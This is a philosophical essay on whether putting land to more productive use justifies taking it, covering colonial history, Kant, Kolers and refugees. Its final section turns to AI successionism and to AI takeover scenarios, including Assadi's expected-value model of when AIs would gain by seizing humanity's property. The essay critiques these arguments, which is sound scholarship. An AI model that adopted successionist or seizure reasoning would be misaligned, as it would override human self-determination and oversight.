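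Derek is poor and ill, and the book is one of his few comforts. He would sell it only because he needs medicine. Amartya is rich and would like to own the book in case he reads it one day, though he probably won't. Dworkin thinks the increase in wealth from transferring the book to Amartya is no gain at all, rather than a gain too small to make up for the injustice to Derek. He thinks it matters no more that the book goes to the person who would pay more for it than that it goes to the person whose name comes first in the alphabet.

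Dworkin accepts that more wealth sometimes leads to other good things. A richer society can afford more medicine, for example, even if Derek gets none. But then those good things are what matter, and anyone who defends a rule of maximizing wealth has to show that it produces more of them than aiming at them more selectively would. A colonist who promised that wheat exports would make everyone richer would have to say who would receive the money and what it would do for them.

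Dworkin's example makes price look like a worse guide to who would benefit more than it often is. If Derek and Amartya had the same income, Amartya's higher offer would be decent evidence that he would get more out of the book. Price is therefore a fair guide when two farmers of similar means bid for a field, but it is close to useless when one bidder is a chartered company and the other is a people that doesn't use money.

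### Kolers on what land is for

The measures in the valley example all treat land as something that produces things. The philosopher Avery Kolers thinks this already takes a side. In *Latin America in Theories of Territorial Rights* (2017), he uses "ethnogeography" to mean a culture's beliefs about what land is and how people relate to it. In what he calls the Anglo-American ethnogeography, land is either a resource or waste. He claims only that this is one culture's view and that people who hold it rarely notice that it is.

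One of Kolers's examples is the Nukak, a nomadic people of the Colombian Amazon. The plant waste they leave at their camps turns into compost, and edible plants grow there after they move on. A visitor would think the Nukak travel between natural patches of fruit trees, but their earlier camps created those patches. Someone who didn't know this might call the forest empty. Kolers adds that a Nukak visitor to an industrial city would find nothing to eat and nowhere to sleep, and might reasonably call the city a wasteland.

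Philosophers in Locke's tradition have tried to include peoples like the Nukak by lowering the standard for what counts as using land. Kolers thinks this leads to a dilemma. If nomads' ways of using land still count as waste, others may take land that the nomads can't live without. If nearly everything counts as use, the standard excludes nobody, including a mining company that fills a valley with uranium waste. He also thinks we shouldn't start by asking who uses land best. In his view, the best use of a place depends, within limits, on who has a right to it.

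Kolers proposes a test he calls plenitude, or fullness. A place is full when it is distinct from other places and varied within, according to the claimants' own idea of land, and when they have a workable plan to keep it that way forever. Outsiders can check some of this for themselves. In his earlier book *Land, Conflict, and Justice*, Kolers points out that people who really know a place can do things like draw maps of it, solve its drainage problems or grow crops there.

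By this test, the hunters in the invented valley have a good claim, and the wheat farmers don't, because their soil is wearing out. Wheat farmers who kept the soil fertile might have a good claim too. Kolers accepts that two peoples can have valid claims to the same place.

In *The universalist dimension of territory* (2017), a review of Kolers's book, Magni argues that he never explains how to choose between rival claims that meet his standard. She also thinks he is less of a pluralist than he seems, since every claimant has to accept one universal value. Her second complaint seems right. A people that believed the world would end soon, and farmed accordingly, would fail his test by a standard it didn't share.

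Kolers's test also has an awkward result for peoples who have already lost their land, because an invader who destroys a forest completely weakens its former owners' claim more than one who leaves it standing. Kolers thinks having once lived in a place doesn't by itself give a people a claim to it now. If ranchers drive a people out of a forest and turn it into exhausted pasture, he says, the old place no longer exists. The people are owed reparations and somewhere they can live as they now want to, but not necessarily that land. He adds that the ranchers' claim is weak too, because they emptied the place.

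### Uses that are worse on every measure

Even Kolers doesn't think standards are entirely up to each culture. He writes that any theory of territory has to recognize that "stomachs must be filled". People who want very different things from a valley can agree that starvation, poisoned wells and ruined soil are bad.

Some uses are also better than others on every measure that anyone involved cares about. Suppose a second group of wheat farmers in the invented valley ploughs straight up and down the slopes. For the same work as the first group, they harvest 350 rations a year instead of 400, and only 20 instead of 40 in the worst year. They also earn less money and lose their soil twice as fast. The first group farms better, however much the soil matters compared with the harvest. Hayter Reed's ban on machinery on the prairie reserves is close to a real example, since it left the farmers with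 less grain for more work.

Lozada shows that a change that increases the total of every good always passes the Kaldor test, even if the goods are distributed in a way that leaves everyone worse off. Suppose two households together get more fish and wheat, but all the fish goes to the household that can't eat fish and all the wheat to the one that can't eat wheat. The change still passes because the households could swap.

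The economist Amartya Sen calculated that Bengal had about 13 per cent more food available in 1943, when famine killed perhaps three million people, than in 1941, when there was no famine. Some historians dispute the harvest figures. But if Sen was right, many people starved because they couldn't afford the food, and a higher yield per acre wouldn't necessarily have saved them.

We can still call one use of land better than another when it is at least as good on every measure that the people concerned accept and better on at least one. We can also call a use better for a particular purpose, such as feeding people this year. But when a new use is better in some ways and worse in others, as wheat is in the valley, we can't tell from the measurements alone which use is better overall.

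A defender of the better-use argument could object that people's disagreement doesn't prove there is no right answer. Perhaps feeding 300 more people does matter more than keeping the soil, whatever the hunters think. He may be right, but he would then have to defend this judgement about what matters, and colonists usually offered figures for yields as if no such judgement were needed.

### Forests as a reason for Indigenous title

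Today people often make a better-use argument on behalf of Indigenous peoples, saying that governments should recognize their title because they look after forests better than others do. In 2021 the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization made this case for Latin America, presenting collective land rights partly as a way to limit climate change.

Jocelyne Sze and colleagues (2022) used satellite data to estimate how much forest was lost between 2010 and 2018 on 3.4 million square kilometres of Indigenous land across the tropics. Such land is often remote, and loggers might have left it alone whoever lived there, so the researchers compared it with unprotected land that was similar in features such as slope and distance from towns. Deforestation was about a fifth lower on the Indigenous land. National parks and other protected areas did about as well, except in Africa, where Indigenous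 land did better.

Matching can't rule out every other difference between the places. The study also included land that Indigenous peoples used or occupied without legal title, so it doesn't show what title adds. In Peru, Allen Blackman and colleagues (2017) found that clearing fell by more than three-quarters in the year a community received title and the year after. But Ariel BenYishay and colleagues (2017) found that formalizing Indigenous land rights in the Brazilian Amazon had no effect on deforestation. The evidence that Indigenous lands keep more of their forest is therefore stronger than the evidence that legal title is the reason.

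This argument relies on the colonists' principle if its supporters think the forest figures show that a people should have title because it protects the forest best. On that reasoning, the people could lose its claim to a park service that protected the forest slightly better. Park authorities have already evicted many people in the name of conservation.

Supporters can use these figures, like the evidence of Aboriginal farming, to correct a false belief without accepting that principle. A government may also have owed a people their land for decades and done nothing. Telling it that title would help with its climate targets gives it another reason to act, but the people's right doesn't come from those targets.

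One way to tell which argument somebody is making is to ask what should happen if a people decides to cut down its trees. In the late 1980s foreign environmentalists celebrated the Kayapó of Brazil for opposing a huge dam, while some Kayapó leaders were selling mahogany from their forest. Beth Conklin and Laura Graham (1995) describe how sympathy for the Kayapó declined when the logging became widely known. Someone who thought the Kayapó owned their land could have regretted the logging, or wanted the same limits on it as on anyone else's logging, without thinking the Kayapó had less right to be there.

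Kolers is in a more difficult position, since he thinks lasting environmental damage undermines a people's claim to a place. But he applies this to everyone, so a rancher who exhausts his pasture weakens his claim too. Supporters of the stewardship argument often apply it only to Indigenous land. A government that followed their version could take a forest from the Kayapó for selling some of its mahogany, but let neighboring ranchers who had cleared nearly all their trees keep their land.

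## The impartial and more productive appropriator

Actual colonizers usually misdescribed the land, set the standard for good use, judged their own claims, kept most of the gains and ignored refusals. Because these faults occurred together, we can't tell from history which would have been enough on its own to make the taking wrong, but we can separate them in a thought experiment.

Suppose a thousand hunters and gardeners live in a valley that a company of farmers from overseas wants. The farmers start with all the colonists' faults and lose them one at a time. By the end they are idealized appropriators who really are more productive and whose claim an impartial party has judged.

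### Removing the faults one at a time

First, we can suppose the farmers are right that they would get 50% more food from the valley than its holders do, and could keep doing so without exhausting the soil. Anyone who objected only that colonists lied about yields would then have no objection. The no-owner principle doesn't help the farmers, because the holders are plainly using the valley. The farmers have to rely on the better-user principle, which Vitoria, Vera Cruz, and Ferguson and Veneziani would all still reject.

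Next, suppose the holders agree that the valley is for feeding people, and that food per acre over a century is the right way to compare uses. The farmers are then no longer imposing their own standard, but the holders still haven't agreed to leave. Similarly, a bad cook can admit that her neighbour would make better dinners in her kitchen without agreeing to give it up.

The case can be changed to include a tribunal. The two peoples choose the judges together, the judges hire their own surveyors, and nobody may touch the land until the judges report. They find for the farmers on every point. This removes most of the worry about biased judgement and abuse. Whether it also answers the objection that one equal may not decide for another depends on what the two peoples asked the judges to decide. If the holders had promised to hand over the valley to whoever won, the farmers' claim would rest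 on that promise. The case therefore assumes that the holders agreed only to a finding about output.

The farmers then offer to share the gains. Every year they will give the holders a fifth more food than the valley now provides, and they will also give them a large reserve to keep in case the deliveries stop. The commoners of Raunds expected to lose their winter milk and get nothing for it, but the holders could not make that complaint. The reserve also addresses part of the concern about domination, since people who depend on someone else for food usually have to do what that person says.

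Finally, the farmers ask, and the holders refuse. They understand the offer and believe the survey, but they want to stay.

Almost everyone except a consequentialist who counts only food still has an objection to this appropriator. If the holders had agreed, this would have been an ordinary sale, so the only remaining dispute is whether better use entitles anyone to override a refusal.

### Kant on settlements that benefit the world

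Kant considered nearly this case in the *Doctrine of Right* (1797). He denied that people have to cultivate land to acquire it. He thought cultivation was only one sign of having taken possession, and that many other signs took less effort. He also held that each people may live as it likes within its own boundaries, and may resist neighbours who try to impose a way of using the land, as when farmers press farming on hunters.

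Kant then asked whether colonists could use force or deceptive purchases to found a lawful society among hunting peoples (6:266 in the standard numbering). The argument for doing so was that large regions that were by then full of people might otherwise have stayed nearly empty. Kant thought anyone could see through this argument, which would let a good end justify any means.

Near the end of the book, he wrote that newcomers need no permission if they settle too far away to interfere with anyone's use of land (6:353). But where shepherds or hunters depend on wide open country, newcomers may settle only by contract, and the contract must not take advantage of the inhabitants' ignorance about giving up land. The sale of a Mexican community's fields for a jug of wine would fail this test even if the governor had been entitled to sell them.

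Kant noted that people defended the use of force by claiming it would civilize the inhabitants and rid Europe of criminals, who might improve overseas. He replied that good intentions could not wash away "the stain of injustice" in the means. He also raised a harder objection, that if everyone had been so scrupulous about force from the beginning, the whole earth might still be lawless. He answered that revolutionaries make the same excuse when they propose to act unjustly once so that justice can flourish afterwards.

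This argument holds even if the benefits were real. Despite their honest survey and generous offer, the farmers would need the holders to agree.

### Whether Kant's theory can protect nomads

Kant's verdict is clear, but the grounds for it are harder to find in his theory. He held that no one person's will can make law for everyone else, so people who claim property have a duty to form a state that can settle their claims, and they may force one another to join. If nomads have no state, settlers could apparently force them into one, which Kant forbids.

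Flikschuh (2017) argues in *Kant's Nomads* that the duty falls only on people who claim property. Nomads, as Kant pictured them, use land without claiming to own it, so they have no such duty for settlers to enforce. The settlers sail under the flag of an existing state and remain bound by its obligations. Where contact is unavoidable, Flikschuh thinks it is essentially up to the inhabitants to set the terms.

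Milioni objects in *Nomads, Territory, and the Kantian State* (2024) that this protects nomads only through the settlers' own law and leaves them no claims of their own against colonizers. The objection is serious because a law can forbid settlers to take land without establishing that the land belongs to the nomads.

Milioni suggests instead that nomads may already have a state. Kant mentioned a nomadic people under a head of state, with no private ownership of land. People who own no land still make agreements and have obligations to their children, so they also need a common way of settling disputes. If nomads have such a way, they can hold secure rights to keep using their country and not to be removed from it. Milioni calls these occupancy rights, a term taken from Stilz. They don't include a right to keep everyone else out or to ruin the land.

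This gives the holders of the valley a claim of their own, though Milioni concedes that Kant might not have accepted it. It also avoids Kant's alarming remark that people can acquire only as much land as they can defend. By that test, a small band with a wide range would own very little, and a well-armed appropriator could own a great deal.

Lo Re (2020), in *Non-State Peoples and Cosmopolitan Exit From the State of Nature*, doubts that the limits on settlers depend on their belonging to a state, because stateless people who arrived by chance ought to face the same limits. On his view, outsiders should treat any people they meet as a legal equal for the purpose of dealing with it, whatever its institutions. The nomads may refuse the settlers' contract, or even refuse to consider its terms, but they may not reject all peaceful contact forever, though nobody may force them to comply with this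 duty. The holders must therefore be willing to talk with the farmers, perhaps more than once, but they don't have to give up the valley.

Jeremy Waldron draws a less protective conclusion from Kant. According to Thomason's *A Kantian Argument for Sovereignty Rights of Indigenous Peoples* (2016), Waldron thinks people who live side by side must share one legal order, even if some of them are there because their ancestors seized the land. Thomason replies that colonists became neighbours by acting for a state that wanted more territory, not by chance. Waldron's argument is more plausible for the great-grandchildren of both peoples, who have nowhere else to go, than for a colonial company that has not yet arrived.

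### Buying the valley instead

Kant's demand for a contract also makes economic sense. Suppose the valley is worth 100 to its holders and 150 to the farmers, counting everything each side expects to get from it. At a price of 125, each side gains 25. Any price between 100 and 150 leaves both better off.

If the farmers seize the valley, they gain 150 and the holders lose 100. The total gain is 50, the same as from a sale, but the holders end up 125 worse off than if they had sold, and the farmers 125 better off. Better use may therefore justify transferring the land, but not taking it without payment. If a farmer says the valley is worth 150 to him but won't offer 101, there is also reason to doubt his claim.

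The farmers could seize the valley and then pay the holders 100, so that nobody loses. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), asked why people shouldn't be free to cross each other's boundaries whenever they pay full compensation. Part of his answer was that the taker would get the whole benefit of the exchange, which a sale would have divided between the two sides. Here the farmers would keep the whole gain of 50. Someone would also have to work out that the valley was worth 100 to the holders, who know that better than anyone.

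A refusal is also evidence. If the holders turn down 149 and aren't bluffing, the valley is worth more than that to them, and the farmers' advantage is probably smaller than it looked or doesn't exist.

### Sales in the shadow of an army

None of this works if the buyer can threaten the seller. According to The American Conservative, *Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney 1994) argued that the choice between fighting Indians for land and negotiating for it depended on the relative costs. Better weapons made fighting more likely, while clear and recognized land rights made bargaining more likely.

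Suppose the farmers are certain to win a war that would cost them 40 and cost the holders the valley plus another 10. War would leave the farmers with 110, so they would pay up to 40 for the valley to avoid fighting. The holders would rather give up the valley for 30 than lose it and another 10 in a war. Both sides therefore prefer a treaty at 30 to war, but it still leaves the holders 70 worse off than if the farmers had stayed at home.

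There is evidence that something like this happened. *The elasticity of force* (Wood 1992) studies treaties between Indian nations and the United States and concludes that the government used its military superiority to lower the prices it paid. *Settler colonialism coercion and activism* (2020) uses game theory to argue that colonizers' actions before a land exchange could undermine consent to it.

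Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* reports that treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840, and that battles outnumbered treaties over the next thirty years. It links the change to the standing army created during the Mexican War. The timing fits, although much else changed in those decades, including the number of settlers. A count of treaties also can't show how many were fair.

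### When a fair sale fails

Even without threats, a sale that would benefit everyone can fall through. Suppose ten families each own a tenth of the valley, each family values its share at 10, and the farmers need the whole valley for an irrigation scheme worth 150 to them. At a price of 13 per share, every family would gain 3 and the farmers would gain 20. But each family knows that the scheme can't go ahead without its land. If they all hold out for 20, the total price is 200, which is more than the scheme is worth, and the sale fails.

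This is a good reason for a government to override some refusals. It doesn't apply to a people that owns its valley together and refuses together, because the farmers have only one seller to satisfy. It is also hard to tell a family that is holding out for more money from one that really values its home at 20.

Poverty causes a different failure. Landless farmers might be able to grow far more than the holders but have no money to buy the land. They could rent, or borrow and repay from the harvest, and if they are more productive, someone has a reason to lend to them. If nobody will, their complaint is about a lack of credit, which the holders of the valley didn't cause. Poor sellers are at risk too, since people who need medicine this winter may accept a price they would otherwise refuse.

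Many people who would sell a house would not sell a family grave, and the Lakota still refuse money for the Black Hills. If no sum would make up for the loss, the taking fails even Kaldor's test, and the farmers would have to look for another valley.

### Compulsory purchase within a shared state

Governments deal with holdouts by compulsory purchase, usually for roads, railways and reservoirs. Sometimes they do it simply because they expect better use. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the United States Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that a Connecticut city could take private homes, with compensation, for a development that was supposed to bring jobs and tax revenue. One of the owners, Wilhelmina Dery, was born in her house in 1918. The development fell through, and the land stood empty for years. (This is the same New London whose boundaries Connecticut had once extended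 over the Mohegans' planting grounds.)

Many Americans thought the decision was wrong, but the owners had protections that the valley's holders lack. They could vote against the city council and sue it, and the city could have taken the mayor's home under the same law. They had also benefited from the power they were objecting to, because they had spent their lives driving on roads built on land that other people had been forced to give up.

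The valley's holders and the farmers' country have never shared a government that could authorize compulsory purchase. So an outsider who sends in bulldozers isn't exercising that power, even if he first offers the full market price.

### Annexation by a better government

The farmers might try to get around this by bringing the valley under their own government first. Functionalist theories seem to allow it. They hold that a state has a right to rule its territory only because it does what states morally ought to do, such as protecting people's rights. Critics object that a better-governing state could then annex a worse-governed neighbour, an objection they call the annexation challenge.

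Taylor, in *Territorial Jurisdiction*, discusses cases in which one state takes over another's territory without violence, respects everyone's rights and then governs justly, as Sweden does in Valentini's story about Canada. Suppose we score governments for justice out of ten, and a state scoring seven has a neighbour scoring nine. If territory belongs to whoever governs best, the neighbour may take the state's territory. A functionalist can avoid this by setting a pass mark of five, above which a state is safe from better rivals. But then a state scoring four has no protection. A higher mark would expose many ordinary governments to annexation, and a much lower one would protect tyrannies.

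Taylor answers that states become liable to more interference as they commit worse injustices, rather than losing all their rights at once, just as an attacker becomes liable to force in proportion to the threat. A moderately unjust state might lose its right against economic sanctions but keep its right against annexation. A state that governs badly only because it is poor has done nothing to lose any of its rights. Taking it over would also be unnecessary if money and training would work as well, just as it is wrong to break an attacker's arm when breaking a finger would stop him.

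His other reply is that people have some freedom in how they serve justice. They may vote for a party that is less egalitarian than justice ideally requires, or spend their evenings gardening instead of campaigning. Within limits, they may also turn down a more just ruler, as long as nobody's basic rights depend on accepting him. If so, it is hard to see why they may not also turn down someone who would grow more wheat on their land.

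It can still be unclear whose refusal counts, since an annexing state could hold a vote that includes its own citizens. David Miller makes the related complaint that neo-Kantian theories of self-determination tacitly rely on the political identities they are supposed to do without.

Stilz offers a case in which the takeover begins justly. In 1945 the Allies had good reason to occupy Germany. If the United States had then kept its zone as a new state of the union and given the residents full rights, most people would think it had wronged them. Taylor believes functionalists can explain the duty to leave. *The Irrelevance of History* defends a purer functionalism, in which a state's right to rule depends on how it performs now and not on past wrongs, though annexing a territory can still be wrong. On this view, the farmers in the valley did wrong when they took over but might still have a right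 to go on governing. That right would not make them owners of the land, but the prospect of gaining it could encourage others to carry out similar takeovers.

International law forbids a state to acquire another's territory by force or threats, even if it would govern the territory well. *The prohibition of annexations and the foundations of modern international law* calls this rule foundational and in danger of erosion. A functionalist could support such a ban simply because most annexations would be violent and predatory. Taylor thinks this reason isn't enough, since it doesn't explain what would be wrong with a takeover that was neither.

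### The best consequentialist case for taking

A consequentialist can make a much better case for these farmers than the colonists made for themselves. The judges were honest, and the holders will eat more than they do now. The extra food will go to people elsewhere who had no say in the refusal. The holders didn't make the valley, and their ancestors may have got it by luck or by war. It isn't obvious why their wish to stay should outweigh what everyone else would gain.

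Nozick thought such reasoning ignored the fact that people are separate, since there is no larger social being for whom one person's gain makes up for another's loss. A critic in *Reading Nozick* (1981) replied that the reasoning doesn't require belief in such a being. It requires only the belief, which most people hold, that it is better for ten people to receive a benefit than for one, and worse for ten to suffer a harm than for one.

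The critic is right that we can compare gains and losses across people, but this shows only that the taking might have better results. Most people who accept such comparisons still think that a surgeon may not kill a healthy man to give his organs to five patients. A consequentialist can fairly answer that taking a valley is different from killing a person, and that no one considers it murder when a government takes land for a railway.

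A stronger objection is that the farmers could usually produce the gain without taking the land. If they grow more because of their seed or their methods, they can sell the seed and teach the methods to anyone in the valley who wants to learn. They can also farm somewhere else and trade. The consequentialist has to compare taking the land with these alternatives as well as with doing nothing, and taking it is best only if the extra food depends on putting these farmers on this land.

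The rule also has to apply to everyone. If the farmers may take the valley because they get 150 from it, somebody who would get 200 may later take it from them. That needn't lead to endless evictions, because an impartial tribunal could count the burden of moving and the anxiety of expecting to move. But it would have to hear claims to land in the farmers' own country too. A consistent consequentialist can accept this, though Roger Williams's opponents did not.

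The value of the extra food depends on who eats it. Fattening cattle for people who already have plenty of beef is a poor reason to overrule a thousand people about where they live. If the food keeps people from starving, that is a very good reason to do something, but then the argument depends mostly on their hunger.

### People who will starve without land

Suppose two hundred refugees reach the valley in open boats and will starve unless they can grow food there. They have no company or navy behind them and can't go back.

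Many people who would turn the farmers away would make an exception here. Taylor allows that infringing a state's rights may sometimes be permissible when it would save many innocent people from death. Grotius held that in extreme need the original right to use the earth in common revives, so a starving person who takes food isn't stealing. He added that the person must first try every other way out, may not take from someone in equal need, and must repay the owner if he can. Kant wrote in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that a country may turn a visitor away only if this won't destroy him, which gives the refugees shelter but not a farm. Flikschuh also raises the possibility that refugees and stateless people are in a different position from colonists.

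The refugees' claim doesn't depend on being good farmers, and the better they farm, the less land they can claim, which is the reverse of the better-user principle. Suppose there are 200 refugees, and the holders live from 700 of their 1,000 acres and could spare the other 300. If each refugee can live from one acre, they need 200 acres. If they are clumsy farmers and need an acre and a half each, they need all 300. If they are experts who can live from half an acre each, they need only 100.

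A claim based on need is also easier to satisfy and easier to lose. The holders could give the refugees fish and maize instead of land. If the refugees can later go home safely, they have no further claim. And a people with little to spare could reasonably say that richer countries ought to help first.

The hardest case is one with no spare land. Suppose the holders need all 1,000 acres of their valley to feed their 1,000 people by hunting and gardening, and 1,000 refugees arrive. An acre of wheat would feed three people instead of one. If half the valley became wheat fields, those fields would feed 1,500 people and the other half would feed 500, so everyone could live. The holders would lose half their land, and half of them would have to live on wheat.

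Here better use is part of the argument, because only the higher yield can feed both peoples. If there is no other way, the hunters probably have to give up some of the land, though they should have a large say in which half to plough and whether to grow the wheat themselves. But the refugees lose their claim to the hunting grounds if a neighbouring country starts sending enough grain every year to feed them, even though an acre of wheat would still feed three times as many people.

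## What follows for claims made on behalf of AI

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI systems to replace humanity. Its supporters mostly argue that AIs could do far more with the future than people could. That argument doesn't depend on need, whereas the refugees in the valley had a claim to land because they would starve without it.

TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* describes Daniel Faggella as the head of an AI research company. He wants people to build a "worthy successor", a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly let it determine the future of life instead of humanity. He also interviews people about what the successor should be like. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in The Trajectory's *Joe Carlsmith*, proposed a wiser civilization that uses AI, so not every answer involves getting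 rid of people.

Sigal Samuel's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026) reports on an invitation-only symposium about AI successionism. She defines AI successionists as people who see AI as humanity's "rightful heir". They think AIs could become our moral superiors, so it would be wrong to hold them back or even to align them with human values. They believe we should hand over the world to AIs even if we go extinct.

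Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the label is too narrow, because many people in Silicon Valley reject AI successionism but still want transformed versions of themselves, merged with machines or uploaded to computers, to replace biological humans. Someone who wanted to stay as they are might not care much whether AI or transformed humans replaced them.

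### Which of the colonists' failures carry over

A successionist could adapt the colonists' four premises fairly easily: people use the world's resources badly, AIs would use them better, better use gives a right to them, and somebody has judged the first two claims to be true.

Colonists were often wrong about who farmed better, but a similar factual reply won't protect people from AIs for long. AI systems already do a good deal of intellectual work better than people, and their lead will probably grow. Listing things AIs can't do is therefore a weak defense of humanity's place, just as disputing the yield of English wheat would be a weak defense of the hunters of Maine.

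The successionist argument depends on more than productivity, though. If AIs feel nothing, a world of only AIs could be very productive without being good for anybody, and no test can yet settle whether they feel anything. A handover might also be impossible to reverse, whereas later farmers could at least use pumps to manage the mistake made by the drainers of the Fens.

The choice of measure is also a problem. People who look for something more fundamental than human happiness often suggest complexity, but by one standard mathematical definition random noise is as complex as anything can be, and entropy is highest when everything has dispersed into a cloud of gas. Faggella proposes "potentia", which one sympathetic reader takes to mean life growing more complex in ways that respect human individuality. On that reading, replacing everyone would do badly. Almost everyone would accept some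 gains, such as cures for diseases, but AIs can provide these without owning the planet, just as the farmers could have sold their seed to the people in the valley.

Nobody has asked humanity whether it consents to handing control to AI. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, describes the idea as extremely unpopular with the public but mainstream in parts of the AI industry. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, denies that he or his company supports it. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, complains that even optimistic visions of the future leave little room for human self-determination. Stilz's account of colonial rule explains why losing self-determination might matter even to people whom an AI government kept rich and healthy, since they would no longer be making the institutions they benefited from.

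The remaining difficulty is who should judge. Teslo quotes someone at a leading AI company who saw permanent rule by an AI as humanity's only future once superintelligence exists. The people who build these systems have much to gain from believing that the systems deserve power, and they may also have an emotional interest in believing it. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that thinking about the dangers of AI is painful, and that people will be drawn to ideas that make humanity's replacement seem heroic or inevitable. This is a reason to check those ideas carefully, though it doesn't show that they are false.

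Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, proposes that people hand over most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect on moral philosophy and change their values as a result, once these AIs are aligned, coherent and well tested. Such an AI might judge a dispute between two countries more fairly than any government would. But in a dispute between AIs and people, it would be a party to the case, as a human judge would be. And if its values kept changing, people would be accepting a judge without knowing what standards it would later apply.

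As in the valley, even a perfectly fair finding that AIs would do more with the world wouldn't oblige anyone to hand it over.

### Staying without proving that it is best

One opponent of successionism argued in a 2026 essay that people don't have to justify their place. The writer imagines a woman who loves a forest and meets a "forest successionist", who offers to replace it with plastic plants and drones that have more of everything she can name, including greenness and birdsong. She can't specify everything she values about the forest, so she can't show that the replacement would leave something out, but it would be absurd for her to agree. The writer concludes that people may protect what is theirs and pursue their own goals even if somebody has "proved" that something else would be better.

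Some commenters thought plastic plants were too easy to argue against. One described a better forest, with climbable trees the size of redwoods, glowing mushrooms to light the paths at night, and no ticks or mosquitoes. He also pointed out that loggers have cut down more than 99 per cent of the original forest in the eastern United States, so the woods people love there are already replacements. If we would welcome a better forest, he suggested, we can't rule out every possible successor to ourselves.

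He also objected that AIs could claim the same permission. If people may keep power without showing that this is best, he asked, why shouldn't AIs claim the whole reachable universe and ignore whatever humans say about morality? Employees of AI companies could likewise refuse to be persuaded and keep building. He thought the essay's position amounted to "might makes right", with humans having the might for now.

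This is a good objection to a rule that everyone may take whatever they want, but not to a rule that everyone may keep what they already hold. AIs can claim the benefit of the second rule without threatening anyone. It would let an AI keep a data centre it had honestly earned, even if people would use the electricity better, but it wouldn't let the AI take a town. The employees can't rely on this rule either if what they are building will displace people who never agreed to it.

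The rule needs a limit on how much anyone may keep. The first families on the island with 900 idle plots were only keeping what they had, and humanity could be in a similar position if it claimed every galaxy and used one planet. The essay's argument gives people a good reason to refuse to leave home, but a much weaker reason to keep others out of places where nobody lives.

### Carlsmith on neighbours who want paperclips

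In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith gives a fuller account of how agents with different values should treat each other. Clippy is an imaginary AI that wants only to make paperclips and would take everyone's atoms to do it. Carlsmith points out that a strict utilitarian with enough power might do the same, because human bodies are an inefficient way to produce pleasure. He thinks decent people differ from Clippy partly because they give weight to what others want. If some aliens don't want to die, that is itself a reason not to kill them, whatever one could make from their planet.

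Much of this decency is respect for boundaries. A liberal may think her neighbour's stamp collection is a waste of money, but she doesn't take the money and spend it better. Carlsmith uses the term "meddling preference" for a wish to control what other people do in their own sphere. Anyone who applies the better-user principle acts on such a preference, since they treat a poor use of land as a reason to take the land away.

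He then separates two fears about AI that people often treat as one. The first is that AIs will kill people, steal their property and overthrow their governments. The second is that AIs will gain power peacefully and use it for things we consider worthless. To test the second, he imagines a group of humans who love paperclips. They are kind, honest and unusually productive, and everyone else gets richer by trading with them. Eventually they control most of the resources of the future and turn them into paperclips, while other people keep very large, secure areas of their own.

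Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but not the same kind of wrong as an invasion. He compares it to two countries racing to settle uninhabited territory, and says distant galaxies don't belong to us in any meaningful sense.

The no-owner principle may finally fit the facts in space, since as far as anyone knows, nobody lives in distant galaxies or uses them. But a fast-moving AI civilization might leave nothing within reach for anyone else, which would violate Locke's own limit on taking, however productive the civilization was.

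If a human woke up among peaceful aliens who spent everything on paperclips and suffered no harm, Carlsmith thinks the human should mostly leave them alone. He likewise thinks that if we come to share the world with AIs whose interests matter morally, they should probably have some say in its future. Excluding them because they aren't human would be prejudice based on species, and a rule that excluded them because their values differ from ours could exclude many humans too.

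He accepts that it is often unclear what belongs to whom, and that people may cross a boundary to stop torture or genocide. A powerful AI could use this exception against humanity. Vitoria held that Spain could intervene to protect innocent people from human sacrifice, and an AI might make a similar case about factory farms, where people keep billions of animals in misery. Because that argument would be about harm rather than better use, it might justify closing the farms, but it wouldn't give the AI a right to the land.

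### Whether AIs would profit from respecting property

Carlsmith addresses agents who care about treating others decently. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi asks what would restrain AIs that don't. He proposes letting AIs earn wages and own property, so that they depend on the same legal system that protects people. Assadi works for a company that sells training environments to AI developers.

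Assadi observes that the other 49 American states could amend the constitution and seize the roughly $1 trillion of property in Alaska. He thinks they refrain mainly because everyone would then fear being next, and would stop working and investing. He cites Russia after 1918, where the Bolsheviks nationalized industry and requisitioned crops, and output collapsed. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so expropriation can't explain the whole collapse. AIs with savings would have similar reasons not to rob people, even if human labour had become worthless.

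Suppose people own 10 per cent of everything and AIs own the other 90. If the AIs took people's share, they would have 100. But if there is a probability q that the seizure destroys confidence in all property and leaves the AIs with nothing, they can expect only 100 × (1 − q), which is less than 90 when q is above 10 per cent. In this simple case, the AIs should expect to lose by the seizure if the risk of collapse is greater than the share that people own, so people would be safer owning a smaller share.

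Daniel Filan pressed Assadi on that risk in AXRP's *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview from February 2026. Filan argued that an American in another state is in much the same position as an Alaskan, but a productive AI isn't in the same position as an idle human. AIs could therefore agree to rob only those who contribute nothing, and the useful ones would have little to fear. Assadi replied that newer AIs will make today's AIs obsolete, so an AI with savings wouldn't want a rule that the useless lose their property. Filan thought AIs might be easier to upgrade than people, in which case they might never become useless.

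Filan also worried that one theft could set off others. If each of a hundred AIs had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of seizing something, there would be a 39 per cent chance that at least one did. Assadi found this somewhat concerning but thought other AIs might police the offenders. He put the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction at very roughly 5 to 10 per cent if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they didn't. His argument depends on there being many AIs, because a single AI that could do everything itself would have nobody to fear.

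Assadi uses the Cherokee to argue that expropriation is often irrational. He thinks Jefferson's farming plan was working, and that Jackson's decision to break the treaties taught other nations never to trust the United States. But the Cherokee are an awkward example for someone who thinks a shared legal system protects the weak. They had treaties, farms and a favourable Supreme Court ruling, and still lost their land. The white Georgians who received it don't seem to have feared for their own farms, since a line that everyone understood separated them from the people whose land was being taken. Filan thought AIs could draw this kind of line.

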